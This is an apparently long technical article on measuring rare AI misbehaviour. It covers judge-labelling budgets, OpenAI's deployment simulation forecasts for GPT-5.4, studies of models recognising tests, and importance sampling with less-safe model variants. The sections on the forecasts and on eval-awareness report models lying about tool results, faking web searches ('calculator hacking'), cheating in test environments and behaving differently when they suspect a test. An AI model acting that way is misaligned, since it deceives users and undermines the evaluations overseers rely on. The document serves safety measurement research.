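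General reviewers can also act as the cheap rater, with experts checking a random share of their labels. Suppose general reviewers cost a tenth as much as experts, catch 90% of the dangerous conversations in the flagged group and wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones. By the formula above, experts should check about 17% of the conversations, which gives the same precision as using experts alone for 43% less money. If the general reviewers wrongly labelled 5% of the harmless conversations, the best mixture would cost about 3% more than experts alone. A small pilot with both groups to measure these error rates is therefore a sensible first expense.

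### Several behaviours and later models

A reviewer can check a conversation for several behaviours in one reading. Suppose the developer wants to measure ten behaviours, each as rare as the one in the invented population and each with an equally good judge. If one reading is enough for all ten, the best split of 5,000 readings is about 3,850 unflagged conversations, which count towards every behaviour, and 115 conversations from each judge's flagged group. The relative standard error for each behaviour would be about 58%, compared with about 155% if the developer ran ten separate studies with 500 labels each.

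*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a judge that cost about a sixteenth as much as the more capable model used for the reference labels. Only 5% of 1,000 prompts got a reference label, and correcting the judge's scores accounted for about 90% of the uncertainty. The paper's formula implies that labelling about 17% would have been best for precision, but the 5% design still ranked the tested systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using reference labels throughout. Sharing one set of reference labels between several systems is riskier than labelling for each separately, but it lowers each system's share of the cost, because the best number of labels grows only with the square root of the number of systems.

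Using the same correction for every system assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every system's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this assumption using J, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same correction for both models could reverse their ranking, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look well supported. In simulations, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model produced intervals whose coverage was close to the intended level.

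The paper recommends checking that J is similar for the two models before sharing a correction, but this check is far too coarse for rare behaviours. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11% on a new model's answers, there would be as many extra false positives as real cases, but J would fall by only 0.0001.

The developer should therefore keep some of the budget for the next model. Holding back 433 of the 5,000 labels raises the current error only from 49% to 51%. If people use those labels to check conversations that the judge flags from the next model, they can estimate how many cases the judge caught, with an error of about 16%. That would be enough to detect a large change in that number, but finding a new kind of failure that the judge passes as harmless would require a fresh sample of unflagged conversations.

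## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before a release

The estimates so far describe models that people were already using. But a developer has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release before there are any conversations with it to sample. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a method called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with the current model and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues tested it on four models in the GPT-5 series, all since superseded, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

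### How the replay works

1. A program picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message, which is called the prefix, and removes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes one reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a judge model for each kind. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
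5. After the release, they run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged both the simulated and the real replies. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the judge flags about the same share of replies before and after release, but not that it flags the right ones.

The rates are per reply, so the rate in the invented population is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI had roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models. If the new model fails as often as the old one, replaying that many would produce two dangerous replies on average, and the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of 71%.

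The simulation also stops after one reply from the new model. The earlier replies came from the old model and the user cannot react to the new one, so the simulation may miss failures that build up over several of the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

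In the main study, the researchers forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly and finalised them before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use.

OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI has such prompts for only nine of the behaviours, all of which involve harmful content.

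The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three launches, the rates of these nine behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models, so each comparison was a tie and counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

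Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
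| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the launches was off by a factor of 1.5. For four behaviours that each occurred in about 1 in 10,000 GPT-5.4 replies, the forecasts were off by factors between 1.05 and 1.6.

Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous rate. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less.

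Williams and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate has hardly changed. Such a bias should largely cancel if the developer uses the simulation only to estimate the change in the rate. For example, a replay of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in real use. The replay of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is 3% lower. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by 3% gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than 36.5 was. For the nine behaviours with published figures for both replays, this adjustment would have reduced the median error from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.25, compared with 1.35 from assuming that the rate would stay the same. Nine results examined in hindsight are weak evidence, but the adjustment needs only one extra replay.

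The average score also reveals little about rare behaviours. The researchers used a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast more the less probable it made the observed count. If the observed rate is θ and the forecast is p, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is about

θ × ln(θ/p) − θ + p.

A forecast of half the observed rate θ receives a penalty of 0.19θ. The penalty for the same twofold error is therefore 70 times as large for fabricated facts, observed at 322 per 100,000, as for extremism, observed at 4.6 per 100,000. Excluding only fabricated facts would have made the average favour the simulation. A developer who cares most about the rarest behaviours should compare the errors one behaviour at a time.

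### Changes after registration

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, before the launch. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse forecast than it was.

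The table shows the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | Compared with the previous rate | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the launch | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

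The researchers warn that the 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI could have used only the March forecasts to decide on the release, and those did not clearly beat either alternative.

### The miss on calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Chance cannot explain this error, because 200,000 replays should have contained about 70 cases at the real rate, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

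To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 5 times when the new model replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays the old model's. The model and the kind of conversation are the same in the first two cases, so the replay environment must have lowered the rate by a factor of 4. Using the old model's conversations then raises it by a factor of 1.6. The two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

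For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this.

The full split comes too late for the release decision, because it requires conversations with the new model. But before the launch, a developer can replay the current model on its own conversations and compare the result with the rate in real use. A large gap would reveal a fault in the environment, though this check would miss a fault that affects only the new model.

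### Smoothing a count of zero

Errors measured as ratios break down when a count is zero, because any positive rate is infinitely many times larger. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if a single case occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K cases in N replies as

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

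The smoothing adds half an imaginary case and half an imaginary harmless reply. Facebook's method for upper limits adds the same amounts to each bucket when there are two buckets. With 200,000 replies, the estimated rate per 100,000 is 0.25 for no cases, 0.75 for one case and 10.25 for twenty. Twenty cases would give 10 without it, so the smoothing hardly matters once there are a few dozen cases.

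When a sample contains no failures, the estimate depends only on the sample size. For a sample of 5,000, it is 1 in 10,000, which happens to be the true rate in the invented population, but a model that never fails would get the same estimate. The developer should still report the count and the upper limit, here 6 in 10,000.

### How rare a new behaviour can be

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour needs a different calculation, because nobody knows in advance what to count. For the audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues set a frequency threshold so that the chance of missing any new behaviour above it would be at most 5%. They assumed that there are at most ten new behaviours and that the audit always detects one that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

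If each of ten behaviours has at most a 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. So the task is to find the rate at which fewer than ten cases turn up only 0.5% of the time. For a rare behaviour, the number of cases nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the sample size times the rate:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005.

The solution is λ ≈ 20. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new misbehaviour, so under these assumptions any that it missed occurred in fewer than 1 in 35,000 conversations.

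OpenAI's June announcement gives a much lower floor, stating that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The difference probably comes from a looser standard and a smaller sample. A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), treats one observed case as the lowest rate a sample can estimate, which is 1 in 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 replies. The same rule gives OpenAI's floor when applied to the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. If a behaviour occurred at that rate, 37% of samples of that size would contain no case.

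| Standard | Lowest rate with 200,000 replies | Lowest rate with 700,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| One case on average | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 95% chance of at least one case | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 234,000 |
| Ten cases needed, up to ten new behaviours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Fifty cases needed, up to ten new behaviours | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows apply when the behaviour is known and the judge is reliable. For unknown behaviours, the relevant figure before a release is 1 in 10,000, because the 700,000 conversations only existed after the release.

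Even that depends on the audit detecting a pattern in ten replies out of 200,000. The evidence that it can is a single retrospective result. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before that launch. This was an easy test because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the launches they simulated.

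Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 30 million replays. They suggest that stratified sampling with weights could help in future, but not if the danger comes from a new ability that the old conversations never bring out.

### Why hard prompts do not give a rate

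Challenging Prompts consists of real user prompts, so one might expect a model's failure rate on it to track its failure rate in use. But OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, and they have no known inclusion probabilities. Suppose that such prompts make up a share h of real use, and that the model fails on a share a of them and a share b of everything else. Then

Rate in use = h × a + (1 − h) × b.

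The test measures only a. If a is 10% and h is 1 in 10,000, these prompts contribute 1 failure per 100,000 replies. The total failure rate could be no higher than that, or it could be eleven times as high if the model also fails on 1 in 10,000 of all other prompts.

OpenAI's results show that one model can fail less often than another on hard prompts but more often in real use. GPT-5 produced hateful content on 11.7% of the hard prompts for that category and in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in real use. GPT-5.4 did so on 5.7% of the hard prompts but in 39.0 of every 100,000 replies. The ratio between the two rates also varies by behaviour. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on the prompts about violence as on those about sexual content, yet in real use it produced forbidden sexual content eight times as often as forbidden violent content.

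Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores into rates. For each behaviour, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, and the forecast from the line was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4. Three points are too few to fit a reliable line, and the score of zero was far outside the range of the earlier scores.

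Hard prompts are still better for testing for severe failures that ordinary users almost never provoke. A thousand requests for help with a biological weapon can show whether a model's refusals hold, while 200,000 ordinary conversations may contain hardly any such requests. OpenAI therefore uses several methods together: fixed test sets for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour (OpenAI, *How we measure alignment*, December 2026).

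### When people use the new model differently

A replay assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts is a request for dangerous help and the new model complies with 10% of these requests, so it gives dangerous help on 1 in 10,000 prompts. If publicity around the launch makes such requests twice as common, that rate doubles to 1 in 5,000, even though the model responds to each prompt as before. Replaying more old conversations would make the 1 in 10,000 estimate more precise but would not account for the change in use.

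In the GPT-5.4 study, this was a smaller problem than the replay environment, but the new model was similar to the old one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. New tools, world events and school holidays can also change what people ask.

The age of the conversations also matters. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, partly because of updates to the models' instructions and other adjustments. The researchers had used conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

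### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. It can include hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests to other computers, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Giving an untested model access to the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents based on GPT-5.4. The simulator could look at four things:

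- the original session, whose results it could reuse when the new agent took the same action
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool responses
- read-only versions of network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of this help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates similar to those in real use.

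These results are encouraging, but the test covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. The original session is also least useful when the new agent does something different, as it would in a new kind of misbehaviour. Even a slightly wrong response can stop an agent from finding a security hole or show it one that does not exist.

The length of the test matters as well. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of tasks in real use, and turned the failures into new adversarial tests. Improving the model on those tests made it behave more safely in use. But somebody has to notice a failure before a test can be built from it.

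### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test, and searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade its work.

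| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The 27% figure covers 15 tests for scheming, and nearly all of it comes from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. Eight of the 15 produced no such remarks, but in almost all of those the separate copy recognised every conversation as a test. The absence of remarks in the reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware it is being tested.

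Knowing that it is being tested does not necessarily make a model behave better. OpenAI compared how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real ones. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

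In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an artificial test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The announcement could also reveal the purpose of the test, which is what mattered in OpenAI's experiment, so the result for Fable 5.2 doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. It comes from a single, very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative.

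*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that the guessed purpose of a test mattered there too. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a prompt was testing its abilities than when it thought the prompt was testing its limits. Knowing how often a model suspects a test is therefore not enough to correct a failure rate, because suspicion can raise or lower it.

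Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

One remedy in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) is to make tests resemble real use, which avoids having to estimate that correction. The GPT-5.2 results suggest that deployment simulation does this well for chats. A more perceptive model might still detect that an earlier reply in the conversation was not in its own style, or that a simulated tool responded oddly, so developers would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

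### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Outside researchers seldom have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time.

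Some errors were much larger than the average of 2.44. In a similar analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the models had few chances to misuse a tool.

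Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was a lie. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat may be more useful for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, that common faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals account for both rankings. In the second case, a model could rank well on both and still have a rare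 catastrophic failure that did not appear in either test.

For tests of agents, outsiders could take prefixes from newer public data, such as the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce searched for overselling and monitor evasion, but they would need simulated tools to replay the sessions. They would also need a developer to compare their forecasts with private rates, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

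## Importance sampling of a model's own answers

OpenAI's replay draws one new reply to each prompt, so it will almost certainly miss a harmful reply that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues found that this can hide a lot of risk when they tested Llama-3.1-8B and four other open models on 313 harmful requests. All five models gave harmful answers to many more requests when they answered each one 10,000 times.

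| Model | Harmful most probable answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Estimating the per-question risk, the probability that one random answer to a given question is harmful, takes many answers if they are sampled directly. Angell and colleagues needed 3.13 million answers per model. Even with 10,000 answers to a question whose risk is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none will be harmful.

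### Weighting answers from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues address this problem with importance sampling. Pinterest used it to choose items from an existing pool, but Angell and colleagues generate each answer as they sample it, using a version of the tested model that gives harmful answers more often. They make this version by altering the model's internal activity while it runs, so that it refuses less.

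Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the less safe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge model calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. With k answers drawn from the less safe version, the estimate is

Estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Anyone with access to both models can calculate p(x) and q(x) for an answer they have drawn, even though there are too many possible answers to list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

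In this example, a question has only three possible answers, and the true risk is 1 in 10,000.

| Answer | Tested model | Less safe version | Estimate from one draw | Chance × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 2.67 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |

The last column adds up to the true risk. The chance of drawing an answer cancels out, as it does with Horvitz and Thompson's weights, so each harmful answer contributes p(x) on average, as long as the less safe version has some chance of giving it.

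With 100 draws, the relative standard error in the example is 12%. Direct sampling would need about 650,000 answers for the same precision.

The variance of a single draw's estimate is Σ p(x)²/q(x) over the harmful answers, minus the square of the risk. It is smallest when q gives harmless answers no probability and keeps the harmful ones in the same proportions as the tested model. In the example, the ideal proposal would give A 80% of the time and B 20%. Each would then have a weight of 1 in 10,000, so a single draw would give the exact risk. The square-root rule for risk scores leads to the same proposal, since each answer's risk here is either 0 or 1. But as in active testing, the ideal proposal requires knowing the risk in advance.

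Angell and colleagues try several settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one closest to the ideal by an estimated score. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but they resemble the tested model's own harmful answers less, so the weights vary more.

### Ten to twenty times fewer answers

With 500 to 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

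The comparison with direct sampling is least reliable when harmful answers are rare, which is when importance sampling would be most useful. If 10,000 direct answers include ten harmful ones, the 95% interval for the risk is about 5 to 18 in 10,000, but if they include only one, it is 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful direct answers. A request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 was therefore included only if it produced a harmful answer by chance, and its reference value was then at least ten times too high. The paper's estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling on this scale.

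These estimates took less compute, which made it practical to study how wording affects risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none intended to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the riskiest paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that many were real. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 tries to 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest paraphrases.

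### Mistakes by the judge

These figures depend on the judge, a small language model that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues count answers that score 0.75 or more as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers. Its false alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers seems to be lower than that. Even if every flag there was wrong, and the false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the 17.9% in the table implies a rate of only about 2 in 100,000. At the same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, false alarms could explain at most 18 of its 74 percentage points.

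Importance sampling makes each false alarm more damaging. In the example, a refusal has a weight of 1.67, about 6,000 times that of harmful answer A. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals, about a quarter of tests with 500 draws would contain at least one false alarm. Each false alarm would add 33 in 10,000 to an estimate that should be 1 in 10,000. The average estimate would be 11 in 10,000, the same as from direct sampling with this judge. But a person can easily find these false alarms by rereading the few flagged answers that contribute most to the estimate.

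### How weights collapse over long answers

The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

p(x)/q(x) = p(x₁)/q(x₁) × p(x₂)/q(x₂) × …

Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, and small differences between the models multiply from token to token, even when they have nothing to do with harm. Suppose that at every step the tested model is equally likely to choose either of two equally good words, while the less safe version chooses one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4, or 1.042, per step, and the effective sample size shrinks by the same factor.

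| Length of answer | What 500 harmful draws are worth |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 332 |
| 50 tokens | 65 |
| 100 tokens | 8 |
| 200 tokens | 0.14 |

At 200 tokens, a typical draw has less than 2% of the average weight. Most estimates are far too low, and a few draws with enormous weights make up the difference.

Angell and colleagues limit this problem in two ways. They can let the less safe version write only the first part of an answer and have the tested model write the rest. The ratio for every later token is then exactly 1, so the weight stops changing. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token.

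Mixing at each token limits the weights much less tightly than mixing whole answers. If a program draws a share α of whole answers from the tested model and the rest from the less safe version, as in Liu's defensive mixture for videos, no weight can exceed 1/α, however long the answer is. If the program instead mixes at each token, every token's probability is at least α times its probability under the tested model. An answer of L tokens is then guaranteed only a probability of at least α^L × p(x), so its weight can be as large as 1/α^L. With α = ½, the limit is 2 for whole-answer mixing, but for token-by-token mixing it is 1,024 after ten tokens and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. Actual weights are usually far below these limits, but whole-answer mixing rules out the extreme cases.

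Modern models often write long private reasoning before they answer, and the weight must include the ratio for every reasoning token to which the two models assign different probabilities. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models without such reasoning. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions, weight collapse could cancel out the whole saving.

### When the less safe version misses a kind of failure

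An estimate can also look precise because the less safe version almost never produces one kind of harmful answer. Suppose that in the three-answer example it gives A 40% of the time but B only once in a million. A test with 500 draws would contain about 200 copies of A, all with the same weight, and 99.95% of tests would contain no B. The typical estimate would be 0.8 in 10,000, with a calculated relative standard error of about 5% and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.89 in 10,000, which excludes the true value of 1 in 10,000. If B appeared, the estimate would jump to about 4%. The estimator is unbiased, but its real relative standard error is about 890%. If the less safe version almost never produced A instead, the typical estimate would be five times too low.

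Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that make the problem clear. If r is the share of harmful answers among those from the less safe version, the squared relative standard error with k draws is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when harmful answers are scarce. D measures how much the proportions of different harmful answers differ from the tested model's. In the original example, the first term is 1.5 and the second is 0.03. When the less safe version misses B, the first term is still 1.5, but the second is about 40,000. The sample can't show this because it doesn't contain the answers that make D large.

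Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced this failure experimentally in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They first used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced very toxic text, and the estimate was only 3% above the reference. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. Direct sampling gave a rate of 29 in 100,000 at the lower threshold, but the reused samples gave 12 in 100,000, which is 58% too low. The less safe version of the model had been tuned to produce the most toxic stories, so it rarely wrote the milder ones that now counted.

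Mixing in whole answers from the tested model limits the damage but rarely reveals the missing kind. If a tenth of the 500 draws came from the tested model, B would still appear in only about one test in 700. A second less safe version, built differently, could expose a gap if its estimate disagreed with the first, though both versions might miss the same thing.

### Training the sampling model

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harm to build and tune their less safe version, but there may be no examples of extremely rare behaviours. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, guided by a substitute measure that gives a signal even before the event has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. The substitute measure must cover every way the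 event can happen, because the penalty can't restore a kind of failure that the measure leaves out.

They tested this on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, both small, old models. Most of the events were that a particular token appeared in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their true probabilities are unusually easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary text, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token, whether or not it writes that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate from every text, so the reference values for even the rarest of these events had relative errors of about 1%.

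For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 draws to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. With training included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling.

Training a copy is not worthwhile for more common events. One test required three particular words in order and had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The trained copy needed 256 draws, compared with 29,000 for direct sampling, which by the rule of three gives a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. But with training included, using the copy took more than twice as much computation as direct sampling. When the words could appear in any order, the reduction in draws was smaller because the copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

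### Copying promising beginnings

Weighted ensembles avoid the product of ratios by drawing every token from the tested model. Liu and colleagues start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers that seem about equally likely to become harmful, then allot about the same number of answers to each group.

Suppose that 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The program picks 50 copies from the 98 ordinary ones and 50 from the two dangerous ones. Each ordinary copy now has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each dangerous copy has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If ten of the dangerous copies end in harmful answers and no others do, the estimated risk is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

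The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the answers. In a group with n places and total weight W, an answer with weight w gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has a weight of W/n, so their average combined weight is still w. Bad sorting increases the variance, though, because many finished answers then share the same few useless beginnings.

The gains so far are modest. On one prompt for the story-writing model, where the risk was about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many answers. It sorted answers by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity score later. Sorting by toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling. The less safe model of Angell and colleagues was also worse, with estimates that varied about as much as those from direct sampling with 60% as many answers. But direct sampling would have returned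 an estimate of zero in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for the less safe model and 3% for the best weighted ensemble.

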